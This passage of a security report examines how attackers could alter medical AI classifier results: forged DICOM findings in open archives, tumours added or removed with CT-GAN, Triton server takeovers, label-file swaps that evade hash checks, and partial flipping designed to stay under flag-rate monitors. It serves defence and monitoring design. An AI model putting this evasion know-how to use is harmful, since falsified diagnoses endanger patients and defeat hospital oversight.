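|---|---|
| None | 7.5 |
| TLS with proof of identity from both ends, and stricter control of shared memory | 6.5 |
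| The same, plus signed instructions | 5.3 |
| Checks on tasks and data while the system runs, including signed responses | 5.3 |
| All of the above | 5.3 |

These scores are best read as a ranking because they rest on analogies with flaws in other products. A drop from 7.5 to 5.3 doesn't mean that attacks become 30% less likely. Signing protects what the assistant's software agents return to the orchestrator, but not the final answer on a clinician's screen. Nagaraja and Bahsi describe the man-in-the-middle attack mainly as a way to change questions before they reach the model, although an attacker in that position could also change the answers.

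### The record of real incidents

A search of the web and news coverage up to early December 2026 found no confirmed case of someone altering the results of a medical classifier in clinical use. The search did not cover the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI.

He and colleagues write that attacks around the world have compromised diagnosis results. They cite two works for this, a study of trends in health data breaches and an analysis of security reports on medical devices. A breach exposes records to unauthorized people, which is a different harm from changing the contents of those records.

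Other sources that might look like evidence of an attack describe possibilities or tests. The OECD's *LLM Cybersecurity Risks in Healthcare Spotlighted* (2025), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards, classes an article on language models in radiology as a hazard. In an interview with Karolinska Institutet (2026), researchers who study the poisoning of medical AI described one of their scenarios, in which people arrange many ordinary-looking visits with scripted histories so that an AI note-taker puts false data into health records. They stressed that their cases were hypothetical.

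*Medical Device Image* (2019), a briefing from the US Department of Health and Human Services, reports a test in which researchers altered 70 CT scans of lungs. Radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with fabricated nodules and judged 94% of the patients healthy when the researchers had removed real cancers from the scans. After the radiologists learned about the tampering, a second set of scans still misled them in 60% of cases with fabricated nodules and 87% of cases with removed cancers. The attack targeted the images themselves, and the same false scans also deceived an AI program.

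Real attacks on hospitals have disrupted results. The news site The Record reports that after a cyberattack affecting pathology services, one London mental health trust estimated that 161,560 reports had been late in entering patient records as of early January 2026. Staff phoned critical results through and uploaded the full reports by hand. The article describes delays but gives no sign that the attackers changed any values.

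The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Ransomware attackers reveal the attack because they want to be paid, while someone who alters a result has good reason to hide it. In the OpenEMR test, the false ECG replaced the true one on the patient's page.

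## AI findings stored in medical image archives

A classifier that reads scans usually sends its finding to the PACS, the archive that holds the scans. A short text version goes separately to the radiology information system (RIS), which keeps the list of scans waiting for a radiologist's report. Anyone who can write to the archive can change the finding after the classifier has computed it, much as the tester changed an ECG through OpenEMR's database.

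### The forms of a finding

The Royal College of Radiologists gives UK guidance on storing AI findings in *Integrating artificial intelligence with the radiology reporting workflows* (2021) and in a 2026 draft of its second edition, *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*. In both, the College prefers two DICOM formats that other software can read: the segmentation, or outline, and the structured report, which holds the finding as text and measurements and can point to the images it describes. Hospitals can also use DICOM presentation states or overlays, which hold marks that the viewer draws over the original image and the radiologist can switch off.

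The remaining option is a secondary capture, a new image with the marks burned into its pixels. In 2021 the Royal College of Radiologists called this "not an acceptable image formatting option" because nobody can switch the marks off. The draft calls it "currently acceptable" but warns that trainees cannot "unsee" burned-in marks and may form their own opinion around them.

| Form | What someone able to write to the archive could change | What a radiologist might notice |
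|---|---|---|
| Structured report | The finding, its measurements or the image it refers to | A contradiction with the outline or with the text in the RIS |
| Segmentation | The outline's size or position, or whether there is one | An outline around normal tissue, or a reported nodule without an outline |
| Removable marks | Arrows and labels; in a presentation state, also the contrast and the visible area | A difference when the marks are switched off |
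| Burned-in picture | Anything in the picture, including its words | A mismatch with the original scan |

Most of these clues help only against an invented finding. A clinician may look again if an arrow points at healthy lung, but if an attacker deletes the arrow marking a real finding, the scan looks like any other negative result.

The text in the radiology information system (RIS) is a better check for tampering in the archive. The Royal College of Radiologists wants the AI platform (the server that runs the classifiers) to send each finding to the RIS in an HL7 v2 message, with an alert for urgent findings such as a brain haemorrhage. The RIS stores the finding so that radiologists can sort their list by it. If an attacker removes a haemorrhage finding only from the archive, it will still appear in the list but not in the image viewer. Software could compare the two automatically, though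 the College does not ask for this in its draft. The comparison would not reveal the tampering if the attacker controlled the AI platform or also rewrote the HL7 message, which is as easy to change as the laboratory results in the Pestilence demonstration.

The HL7 notice that the analysis is complete and the declaration of what the classifier looked for are also worth protecting. The notice moves the scan onto the reporting list, so a premature one could lead a radiologist to report the scan before the AI finding arrives. The declaration is stored with the scan and lists the abnormalities the classifier looked for, along with its sensitivity and specificity. If an attacker adds "pneumothorax" to that list, a radiologist could take the absence of a finding as a negative result for a condition the classifier never checked for.

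### Identification by name

DICOM systems traditionally identify one another by an application entity title, a name of up to 16 characters that an administrator configures on each machine. A machine that opens a connection sends its own title and the title of the machine it is connecting to. Some archives refuse connections with unrecognised titles, and others accept any title.

A program's title does not prove its identity. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* explains that titles exist to route messages, that they cross the network unencrypted, and that any program can claim any title. Titles are often not secret either. In *Millions of Patient Records at Risk*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Yazdanmehr (2023) pointed out that manufacturers publish their products' default titles. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* found that 170 directory servers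 running beside DICOM services gave out titles without authentication.

The DICOM standard defines a login with a password or a signed token, as well as TLS and digital signatures. All of these are optional, and a server may ignore the login details it receives.

Archives often check nothing further after accepting a connection. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* describes installing four archive products and two viewers from five vendors. None required authentication, and with the basic installation, each let any connected machine use every DICOM command, including the one that stores new objects. An archive set up this way will accept a false structured report from a connected laptop and file it under the patient and examination identified in it.

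If the archive keeps both the true and the false report, the radiologist sees two contradictory AI results for one scan, which ought to raise suspicion. If the archive lets a new object replace an old one with the same identifier, the radiologist sees only the false result.

Yazdanmehr showed that someone who can read the identifiers of an existing image series can add a fake image to it, and viewers then receive the fake with the genuine images. The proposed remedy is for archives to refuse additions to a series after a set time, such as an hour after the last image. This would protect finished scans, but it would not stop a false AI finding that arrives as a new series, as findings normally do.

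### Archives reachable from the internet

Researchers have been counting exposed archives for about a decade. *Unprotected image servers remain a global problem*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an early survey by Oleg Pianykh and Sampson Abiola of Massachusetts General Hospital. Their program contacted internet addresses and recorded which ones answered DICOM requests. They found 2,773 unprotected servers, 29% of which were completely open and could transfer patient data. According to AuntMinnie's *Cybersecurity remains a problem in radiology*, the number of unprotected servers rose visibly in eight countries between 2014 and 2016 and fell in only four. HHS (2021) warned that 130 health systems were exposing about 275 million images from more than 2 million patients.

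Four newer surveys used different methods. Yazdanmehr scanned the internet for more than six months, removed decoys and veterinary servers, and tested whether the rest would return data. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks* requested one patient record from each server and checked only whether the request succeeded. In *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, Huq and Alves used data from a commercial index of internet-connected devices and did not contact the servers. They work for TrendAI, which sells security products for such systems. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* opened a connection and sent a harmless test command, but requested no records.

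| Survey | Date | DICOM services found | Disclosure of records | Changes to records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yazdanmehr | 2023 | 3,806 | 1,159 offered search and retrieval | Not tested; 2,647 offered storage only |
| *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks* | October 2025 | 9,141 | 1,780 gave access without authentication | Not tested |
| Huq and Alves | November to December 2025 | 3,627 | Not tested | Not tested |
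| *Is That Really My X-Ray?* | January 2026 | 3,979 that accepted unauthenticated connections | Not tested | Not tested |

None of the four studies tested whether strangers could change records, because that would have meant writing to files that might belong to real patients. The number of archives that permit changes is therefore unknown, and the number that disclose records is a poor estimate of it. In Yazdanmehr's survey, 70% of the servers offered storage but no way to search or retrieve records. A count of data leaks would miss these servers, yet storage is the service an attacker needs to plant a false finding. Conversely, a server may let anyone read records but restrict who can store them.

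There is some indirect evidence that many servers would accept changes. Laboratory tests in *Is That Really My X-Ray?* suggest that a server that accepts a stranger's connection usually accepts objects from that stranger too. In the October 2025 scan, 397 DICOM systems also ran old versions of a common software toolkit with published flaws that let an attacker write files to the server.

The scans of October 2025 and January 2026 agree more closely than their totals suggest. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks* reports 9,141 services, but only 4,562 of them accepted a connection, and the scan did not filter out decoys. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* reports an initial count of 6,646 machines, 39% of which were then removed as decoys and other noise.

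The surveys disagree about how many servers check titles. Huq and Alves report that 99.56% accepted a default title, but this is probably too high for exposed archives in general because they kept only servers that had given a valid reply to a connection request. In *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks*, 3,355 services refused because they did not recognise the title. But the check gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* tried up to five titles per server, and only 42 of the 4,021 servers left after filtering still refused. Yazdanmehr counted 128 servers with strong checks, such as an unguessable title or a list of permitted network addresses. That is 3.4% of the total, although the talk gives the share as less than 1%.

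It is also unclear how many of these servers belong to hospitals. The January 2026 scan linked only five addresses to hospitals and several to clinics, though such links are hard to establish. Many servers seem to hold real data, because Yazdanmehr found 16.1 million records with personal details such as names and dates of birth, but no survey counted AI findings.

Warning operators about exposed DICOM machines has had little effect. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks* reports that the number of exposed machines had fallen by 1.64% four weeks after the researchers contacted operators. About half of the services seen in January 2026 were already unreachable by April, before operators had received any warning. The researchers attribute this mainly to changing addresses and temporary installations.

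### The Orthanc default

Orthanc is an open-source image server that hospitals and researchers can use as a small PACS. CISA's February 2025 advisory *Orthanc Server* reports that, in versions before 1.5.8, turning on remote access did not also turn on the password check by default. Unless the operator turned it on separately, anyone who could reach the server over the network could access it without a password.

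According to CISA, an attacker could use the missing authentication in the Orthanc server to read sensitive information, modify records or stop the server from working. If the server stores AI findings, modifying one is an output integrity attack. The flaw scores 9.8 out of 10 for severity because the attack is simple and needs neither an account nor any action by a user. MITRE's *Orthanc Server Missing Authentication for Critical Function* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, includes CISA's assessment that attackers could automate the attack. CISA knew of no cases of its use.

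Operators can fix this by installing the latest version or turning on authentication in the configuration file. CISA also recommends keeping the server off the internet and behind a firewall. Operators should check the setting after an update too, because someone can still turn off a safe default.

Turning on the password check protects only Orthanc's web interface. Other machines can still reach the server through the DICOM protocol, where it may identify them by their titles alone. The surveys do not show how many old Orthanc servers remain. Huq and Alves counted 1,073 servers on a network port that Orthanc commonly uses, but other products also use that port.

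### Tumours added to and removed from scans

An attacker who can reach the archive or the network around it can change the scan instead of the finding. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that adds lung cancer to a CT scan or removes it, and is the source of the altered scans described in the 2019 HHS briefing.

The program uses a generative adversarial network, which is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The first generates images and the second classifies images as real or fake, which trains the first to make more convincing fakes. Mirsky and colleagues trained one pair on large nodules, which may be cancer, and another on tiny harmless ones. To alter a scan, the program cuts out a small cube of lung and blanks its centre. The first network fills the gap with tissue that fits the surroundings, and the program pastes the cube back with matching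 image noise. Because the program changes only a small cube, it doesn't have to generate a whole scan of more than 150 million points, and the rest of the patient's anatomy stays the same.

Three radiologists with two to seven years of experience read 80 scans without knowing about the tampering. The program had added cancer to 30 scans and removed it from another 30, and the other 20 were untouched. The radiologists reported cancer in 89 of the 90 readings of scans with added cancer. They found none in 81 of the 90 readings (90%) of scans with cancer removed. (The 94% in the HHS briefing is closer to the share of individual removed nodules that they missed.) They made one error in 60 readings of the untouched scans.

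A classifier that had won a public competition for diagnosing lung cancer did no better. It reported cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours and missed it in 26 of the 30 scans with tumours removed. These figures come from the paper's detailed results, but its introduction states that the attack on the classifier succeeded every time.

The radiologists then learned about the attack and looked for tampering in 20 more scans, half of them altered. In the paper's detailed results, the attack succeeded 70% of the time for added cancers and 90% for removed ones, somewhat higher than the briefing's figures. The radiologists also suspected genuine scans and had little confidence in their answers. A cruder method was much easier to spot. When Mirsky and colleagues pasted ready-made tumours into ten scans, one of the radiologists recognised all ten as fake.

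To test whether an attacker could intercept scans, the team, with a hospital's permission, connected a small computer between its CT scanner and its network. They scanned a medical dummy and captured the images on their way to the archive. One copy was sent unencrypted. A second was sent over TLS, but the team could read it too, which suggests that TLS was set up incorrectly. The PACS supplier, which has more than 2,000 installations, told the team that its hospitals do not encrypt this traffic.

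A signature on the classifier's output would not have detected the altered scans. If the attacker changes the image *x* to *x′* before the classifier processes it, the classifier correctly computes *f(x′)* and the AI platform signs that result. Nobody changes the result afterward, so every later signature check succeeds.

An attacker who alters a scan in the PACS can mislead the classifier only if the classifier reads the scan afterwards. In the 2021 guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, scans go from the scanner to the AI platform before they reach the PACS. An attacker with access only to the PACS would therefore alter the scan too late to mislead the classifier. If the attacker had removed a nodule, the radiologist might see it marked in what looks like healthy lung. That could expose the tampering, though the radiologist could also dismiss the mark as an AI error. In the 2026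 draft, the platform fetches scans from the PACS, so a scan altered there before the platform fetches it misleads both the classifier and the radiologist.

Mirsky and colleagues consider a signature made by the scanner the best way to detect such changes. The AI platform and the viewer would both have to check it. DICOM supports these signatures, but the team had never seen one used in a PACS. Clunie, who edits the DICOM standard, explains in *Medical Image Integrity Issues* that people usually consider reliable transport and storage sufficient, and describes hashes and signatures as "unusual, unnecessary, expensive". Reliable transport and storage protect against accidental damage, but a forged scan would be transmitted and stored just as reliably. A scanner's signature also covers only the scan, so the AI finding, a separate object created later by another machine, needs its own signature.

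## Model servers that accept commands from anyone

Even a strict archive that accepts findings only from the AI server will accept a false one if an attacker controls the serving software.

### From request to label

Serving software also prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs. *Implementation and prospective real-time evaluation of a generalized system for in-clinic deployment* describes a system at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) in which a separate small program handles each step. One program selects the right images from the examination, and another prepares them, for example by cropping them or evening out their brightness. After the model computes its output, a further program derives values such as a tumour's volume, and the last one exports the result. Each program reads the previous one's output from shared storage, so an attacker who can write to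 that storage could change a result between two steps without altering any program.

A classifier with two labels shows how the model's output becomes a word. The model computes a number *z* from the image, and a standard formula turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

If *p* is above the threshold, the software chooses position 1; otherwise, it chooses position 0. It then returns the name listed for that position in the label file. In the invented example below, *z* is 2.2, so *p* is 0.90. Each of the three changes turns this patient's "fracture" into "no fracture".

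| Step | Normal operation | Attacker's change | Patients affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.90 is above 0.50, so position 1 | Raise the threshold to 0.95 | Those who score between 0.50 and 0.95 |
| Label lookup | Position 1 means "fracture" | Exchange the two names | Everyone |
| Response | The server returns "fracture" | Rewrite the response | Anyone the attacker chooses |

An attacker who rewrites the response can also change any fracture score it includes to match the altered label. If the attacker leaves the score unchanged, a careful reader might notice 0.90 beside "no fracture".

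After any of these changes, the weights file still matches its published hash. The hash depends only on the contents of that file, while the threshold, the label names and the code that writes the response are usually stored elsewhere. (If the developer builds the threshold into the model file, the hash does cover it.) The model name and version that UCSF stores with every result would also remain correct.

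UCSF's results page for brain tumours shows a tumour's volume in red if the tumour has grown by at least 40% since the baseline scan, a threshold set by the user. If an attacker raised the threshold to 80%, the page would still show the correct volume for a tumour that had grown by 50%, but no longer in red.

A hospital can widen the check by hashing the whole package, including the settings, the label file and the code. This would catch altered files, but not changes an attacker made to the program only in the server's memory. An attacker with full control of the server can also fake the result of any check that runs on it.

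### The Triton flaws

UCSF runs its models on NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, an open-source program that can serve models from any major AI framework. Triton also lets operators add their own Python code to convert inputs and outputs, so the code that determines what a prediction looks like can be separate from the model. *Koina*, a public service for protein research, uses such code so that people can run its models without knowing how to prepare the data or interpret the raw output.

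In August 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed three flaws in the part of Triton that runs Python code. According to Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, a remote attacker without an account could combine them to take complete control of the server, starting from a minor leak of internal information. Some models in other formats also rely on this part of Triton, so a hospital could be vulnerable even if its classifier was not written in Python.

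According to Wiz, an attacker could make the model's output "incorrect, biased, or malicious", as well as steal models, read the data they process and attack other systems from the server. NVIDIA's description in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), the catalogue entry for the main flaw, lists "data tampering" but does not mention predictions. SecurityWeek reports that the other two flaws led only to information disclosure. Wiz does not describe altering a prediction in a test, but anyone who controls the server can change what it returns.

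The main flaw scores 8.1 out of 10 for severity. An attacker needs neither an account nor any action by a user, but the attack is complex. Two days after the disclosure, CISA recorded no known exploitation and judged that attackers could not automate it.

NVIDIA published the fix, version 25.07 of both Triton and its Python component, on 4 August 2025, 81 days after Wiz reported the flaws. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) covers nine flaws, and the four that could lead to data tampering could also let an attacker run code. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes one of the nine, which was reported through the hacking contest Pwn2Own. An attacker could exploit it without authentication and, by combining it with other flaws, run code as root, the account with full rights over a machine.

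Operators who installed version 25.07 soon had to update again. ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, warned of another flaw in the Python component, with a severity score of 9.8, and more flaws followed in 2026.

| Disclosed | Weakness | Severity score | Data tampering listed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Three flaws that together allow a takeover | 8.1 for the main flaw | Yes | 25.07 |
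| September 2025 | Unsafe handling of a model's name in management commands | 9.8 | Yes | 25.08 |
| May 2026 | Authentication bypass | 9.8 | Yes | 26.03 |
| July 2026 | Another authentication bypass | 6.5 | Yes | A version after 26.04 |

An authentication bypass lets an attacker get past an identity check even if the operator has turned it on. In assessments included in MITRE's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026) and MITRE's *CVE-2026-47481* (2026), CISA found that attackers could automate exploitation of both flaws, but had recorded no exploitation of either at the time. The July score of 6.5 looks low for a flaw whose description lists running code among the possible effects. The scorers assumed only limited harm to data, so the score is not a good reason for a hospital that uses Triton for diagnoses to delay patching. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation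 for August 2026* (2026) reports five more flaws, which NVIDIA fixed in version 26.06. Three could stop the server from working, and two could let an attacker run code.

Updates alone are not enough, because NVIDIA does not intend Triton to be exposed directly to untrusted users. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* describes a typical installation in which a separate gateway checks who is connecting and what they may do, and passes only approved requests to Triton. Encryption and authentication for one of Triton's two main network interfaces are off by default, and NVIDIA recommends turning them on if there is no gateway. Triton also does not accept new or changed models while it is running, unless an operator allows it. NVIDIA warns that anyone able to supply a model may then be able to run code on the server.

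A gateway in front of the server would have stopped unauthorised callers from reaching the 2025 flaws, but it might not have stopped an attacker who had taken over an authorised hospital computer. Much of the attack used ordinary types of request, which a gateway that checks only identity would let through. NVIDIA therefore advises operators to validate the contents of requests even from authenticated callers.

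### Similar flaws in other products

In 2023, TorchServe, a server for models built with the PyTorch framework, opened its management interface to the network without authentication by default. Oligo Security's *ShellTorch* explains that this and other flaws allowed a full takeover and could be used "to alter the model's results". Oligo Security records that Meta changed the default on 2 October 2023. TorchServe now requires an access token by default, according to its documentation, PyTorch's *TorchServe*. However, its developers no longer maintain it and plan no further security patches, so a hospital should not choose it for a new system.

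The closest parallels from late 2026 are in software for large language models. In *Breaking LiteLLM*, Shriki (2026) examined LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from applications to such models. Of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM installations reachable from the internet, 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no authentication. Another flaw let a logged-in user run code with full rights over the machine. An attacker with that access could presumably change answers before they reach the application. A gateway therefore protects a model server only if the operator secures the gateway too.

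In October 2026, The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* reported a flaw in LMCache, which saves intermediate computations so that language models do not have to repeat them. Attackers could run code on it without authenticating if the operator had made one of its servers reachable from other machines. There was no fix at the time.

*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a much larger count by Mysterium VPN, which found 36,769 AI services exposed to the internet. Only 2% required a login at the web level. The company sells privacy products, and its total does not show how many of these services belong to hospitals or return anything a clinician would use.

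Triton is the only one of these products with documented use in hospitals. UCSF ran it on virtual machines inside its own infrastructure, and administrators reached them through a separate server that controlled access. NYU Langone Health in New York used a modified version called NYUTriton. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* describes how this server connected a language model to the patient record through FHIR. Both accounts date from 2023, so they do not show that either hospital was running a vulnerable version two years later. A modified version may take longer to fix, because the hospital's engineers have to add NVIDIA's patch to their own copy.

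A search of PubMed, the database of medical research, found no clinical deployment of TorchServe, and the disclosures about LiteLLM and LMCache document no medical use. This is only weak evidence that hospitals don't use these programs, since a hospital can use a program without publishing the fact, or buy a product that contains it. Hospitals also use other serving software. *Research-based clinical deployment of artificial intelligence algorithm for prostate MRI* describes a server that runs MONAI Deploy, a toolkit for medical imaging models, behind a radiology department's firewall.

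### A man in the middle of a classifier

An attacker who cannot take over the server may still control part of the path between the server and the source of its images. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019) tested an attack from this position in *Man-in-the-Middle Attacks against Machine Learning Classifiers via Malicious Generative Models*. The attack changed the images sent to the classifier rather than the results it returned, and none of the images was medical.

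The attack uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. One network, the encoder, compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the other, the decoder, rebuilds the image from them. Some systems use such a pair to compress images or remove noise before classification. Wang and colleagues trained a malicious decoder to rebuild each image *x* as a similar image *g(x)* that the classifier *f* gets wrong:

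*f(g(x))* ≠ *f(x)*

The training rewarded the decoder for misleading the classifier and penalised it for differences from the original image. Wang and colleagues tested it on 1,000 handwritten digits and 1,000 small colour photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. When the attacker knew the classifier's parameters and wanted a particular wrong label, the attack succeeded about 98% of the time for digits and more than 99% for photographs. An attacker without that knowledge had to train the decoder on a substitute classifier, and average success fell to about 38% for digits and 58% for photographs. Altering a digit took 0.2 milliseconds, compared with almost two seconds for a standard method, which is fast enough to alter images as they pass through.

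Wang and colleagues also discuss, without testing it, an attack on the client program that sends images to a cloud classifier and receives its answers. They consider false answers an obvious aim for an attacker, but think answers would be difficult to change in transit because the connection is encrypted. The attacker could instead take over the client program and invent answers on the user's computer, but Wang and colleagues expect network monitoring to detect this easily. They suggest a stealthier method, in which the compromised client sends each request to the attacker's own model on the same computer. That model alters the image and forwards it to the real classifier, which returns its genuine answer for the altered image.

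They probably underestimate how easily an attacker could hide false answers. A compromised client could send the true image, receive the true answer and display a different one, and the network traffic would look normal. TLS would not prevent this because its protection ends at the client. Inside a hospital, the attacker may not need to take over the client, since DICOM and HL7 v2 connections are often unencrypted.

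### Tampering before the computation

The 81.56% figure for attacks on mobile apps comes from *Beyond the Model* (2023), which collected 517 apps with deep-learning models from Google Play. Of these, 320 used Google's ML Kit, and the study inserted malicious preprocessing code into 261 of those 320 (81.56%). The figure therefore counts apps that could be modified, not wrong predictions. The study then tested a random selection of the modified apps, and most no longer worked normally on any input. An attacker who wants a reversed result to go unnoticed would have to be more careful, because users soon notice an app that fails on everything.

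This attack changes the input, so an investigator needs both the original image and the prepared version the model received to distinguish it from a changed threshold or label file. If the server keeps only the original, rerunning the approved software on it will show that the result was wrong, but not whether the attacker acted before or after the model ran.

Few defences against altered inputs exist for phones and similar devices. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* reviewed 71 works and found no papers on defending against adversarial attacks, although about a third of the attack literature concerned them.

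### A valid signature on a false result

If an attacker who controls the server changes "fracture" to "no fracture" before the signing step, every archive and viewer that checks the signature will find it valid.

NVIDIA warns that Triton does not isolate the code that runs with a model, and that this code can use any credentials available to its process. If the signing key is among them, an attacker may be able to sign results for images that the model never processed. Keeping the key on a separate machine or in a protected chip makes it harder to steal, but a compromised server can still submit false results for signing. The receiver would also need evidence that the approved software produced the result, which hardware attestation is meant to provide.

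## A worked example: reversed results for 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital runs a classifier on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90. The classifier flags 90 of the diseased patients and misses 10. It clears 810 of the 900 healthy patients and flags the other 90 by mistake, so it flags 180 patients in all. Real products have similar rates of sensitivity and specificity. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) reports a sensitivity of 88.7% and a specificity of 87.4% for a commercial breast cancer detection program.

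If an attacker reverses every result, for example by exchanging the two names in the label file, the flagged and cleared patients change places.

| | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, normal operation | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Cleared, normal operation | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Flagged, after reversal | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Cleared, after reversal | 90 | 90 | 180 |

After the reversal, the hospital clears 90 diseased patients instead of 10. Half of all cleared patients now have the disease, compared with about 1 in 80 in normal operation, so a negative result is no longer reassuring.

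### Flipping only some of the results

An attacker who wants to attract less attention can flip each result with probability *f*, whether it is positive or negative. A diseased patient can then end up flagged in two ways. Either the classifier flags the patient and the attacker leaves the result alone, or the classifier misses the patient and the attacker flips the result. Adding the two probabilities gives the new sensitivity:

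*s′* = *s*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *s*)*f* = *s* + *f*(1 − 2*s*)

The same reasoning works for any group of patients. Specificity *c* becomes *c* + *f*(1 − 2*c*), and the flag rate *p* becomes:

*p′* = *p* + *f*(1 − 2*p*)

Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 measures how much a yes/no test reveals. It is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a coin toss. Flipping adds *f*(1 − 2*s*) + *f*(1 − 2*c*) to it, which equals −2*f*(*s* + *c* − 1), so:

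*s′* + *c′* − 1 = (*s* + *c* − 1)(1 − 2*f*)

For the 1,000 patients, the averages are:

| Results flipped | Patients flagged | Diseased patients missed | Sensitivity + specificity − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 212 | 14 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 500 | 50 | 0 |
| 100% | 820 | 90 | −0.80 |

Reversing every result does the most harm while nobody knows about it, but no information is lost, because anyone who learns of the reversal can flip the results back. If half the results are flipped at random, they no longer carry any information about the patients.

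### What happens to the AUC

Developers often summarise a classifier by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the share of healthy patients flagged at every threshold. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* defines the AUC more intuitively as the probability that a randomly chosen diseased person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one.

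An attacker could reverse the results by replacing every score *q* with 1 − *q*. The AUC is the share of pairs of one diseased and one healthy person in which the diseased person has the higher score, with ties counted as half. The attack reverses the order in every pair except ties, so an AUC of *A* becomes 1 − *A*. The breast cancer program's AUC of 0.942 would become 0.058.

An AUC far below 0.5 strongly suggests reversal, but not necessarily an attack. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* explains that an analyst can produce such an AUC by telling the statistics software to read a test in the wrong direction. Calculating an AUC requires the classifier's scores and the true diagnoses, which may take years to establish. If the attacker swaps only the words "disease" and "no disease", an AUC calculated from the scores stays at 0.942, so the hospital should also calculate sensitivity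 and specificity from the words that clinicians see.

### What the flag rate would reveal

The flag rate needs no diagnoses, so a hospital can follow it from day to day. It varies by chance, and its standard error for *n* patients is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.18 × 0.82/1,000) ≈ 0.012

That is 1.2 percentage points. If nothing changes, about 95% of batches of 1,000 similar patients will have a flag rate between 15.6% and 20.4%.

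| Attack | Flag rate | Distance from 18% |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse every result | 82% | 53 standard errors |
| Flip 5% at random | 21.2% | 2.6 standard errors |
| Hide 9 true positives | 17.1% | 0.7 standard errors |
| Hide 9 true positives and flag 9 cleared healthy patients | 18% | None |

Full reversal is obvious from the flag rate. Hiding 9 true positives lowers sensitivity from 90% to 81%, but the flag rate falls by only 0.9 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance among 1,000 patients. If the attacker kept hiding one true positive in ten, the drop would reach two standard errors after about 7,300 patients. The swap never shows in the flag rate, however long it continues.

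At a flag rate of 50%, even full reversal leaves the rate unchanged, because 1 − 2*p* is then zero. If 500 of the 1,000 patients had the disease, the classifier would flag 450 of them and 50 healthy patients, 500 in total. After reversal, the other 50 diseased patients and 450 healthy ones would be flagged, which is also 500. A clinic where about half the patients have the disease therefore can't rely on this check.

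Practical monitoring systems are less sensitive than the standard error suggests, because they must avoid frequent false alarms. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested one such system with two commercial chest X-ray programs and past X-rays from two NHS trusts. For each finding, the system predicts how likely a positive result is from the patient's age and sex, then adds up the evidence that the odds have doubled or halved. If a classifier normally flags 18% of patients, a chart with these settings would accumulate evidence of a fall only if the rate dropped below about 13.6%. An attacker could hide some 40 positives per 1,000 patients without crossing that threshold. Randomly flipping 5% of results would probably go undetected too, since the chart for a rise would accumulate evidence only if the rate exceeded about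 23.9%.

More sensitive settings would produce more alarms with innocent causes. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, describe a model that warns of organ failure in intensive care at the University Hospital of Bern. It raised 16.5% of its alarms in the first hour after admission, when physicians were already at the bedside, so the hospital stopped notifying them of those alarms. That legitimate change removed about a sixth of the notifications, a larger share than the twentieth of positives removed by hiding 9 of 180.

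Even a large drop in the positive rate helps only if someone investigates it. In 2021 the Immensa laboratory in Wolverhampton set the wrong threshold for its COVID-19 tests. This had the same effect as raising a classifier's threshold, though it was neither an attack nor an AI failure. Health Business' *Errors at Wolverhampton testing lab led to incorrect reporting* gives the official estimate of about 39,000 false negatives, around 10% of the samples tested there between 2 September and 12 October. On roughly 390,000 samples, chance would not explain a positive rate 10 points too low. According to the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA, 2022), missed opportunities delayed the investigation into why so many people had tested positive on a rapid test and then negative on the laboratory one. The agency now compares positive rates across the country and monitors laboratory reports daily.

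Other common measures would miss even a full reversal. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayo Clinic counts the weekly runs of its 17 radiology algorithms. The count exposed two faults when it fell to zero because images no longer reached the algorithm, but a classifier with reversed results runs as often as before. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) includes "system integrity" in the framework used at Stanford Health Care, but the term there covers uptime, software errors and the side effects of IT changes, not tampering.

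Many hospitals may have less than this. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for monitoring after deployment. The American College of Radiology (2026) has since approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI and described the technical design of Assess-AI, a registry that helps practices monitor their AI products. Whoever counts the results has to collect them at the clinician's end of the output path to avoid the blind spot of the monitor in Jaal and Bahsi's design.

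### Test cases with known answers

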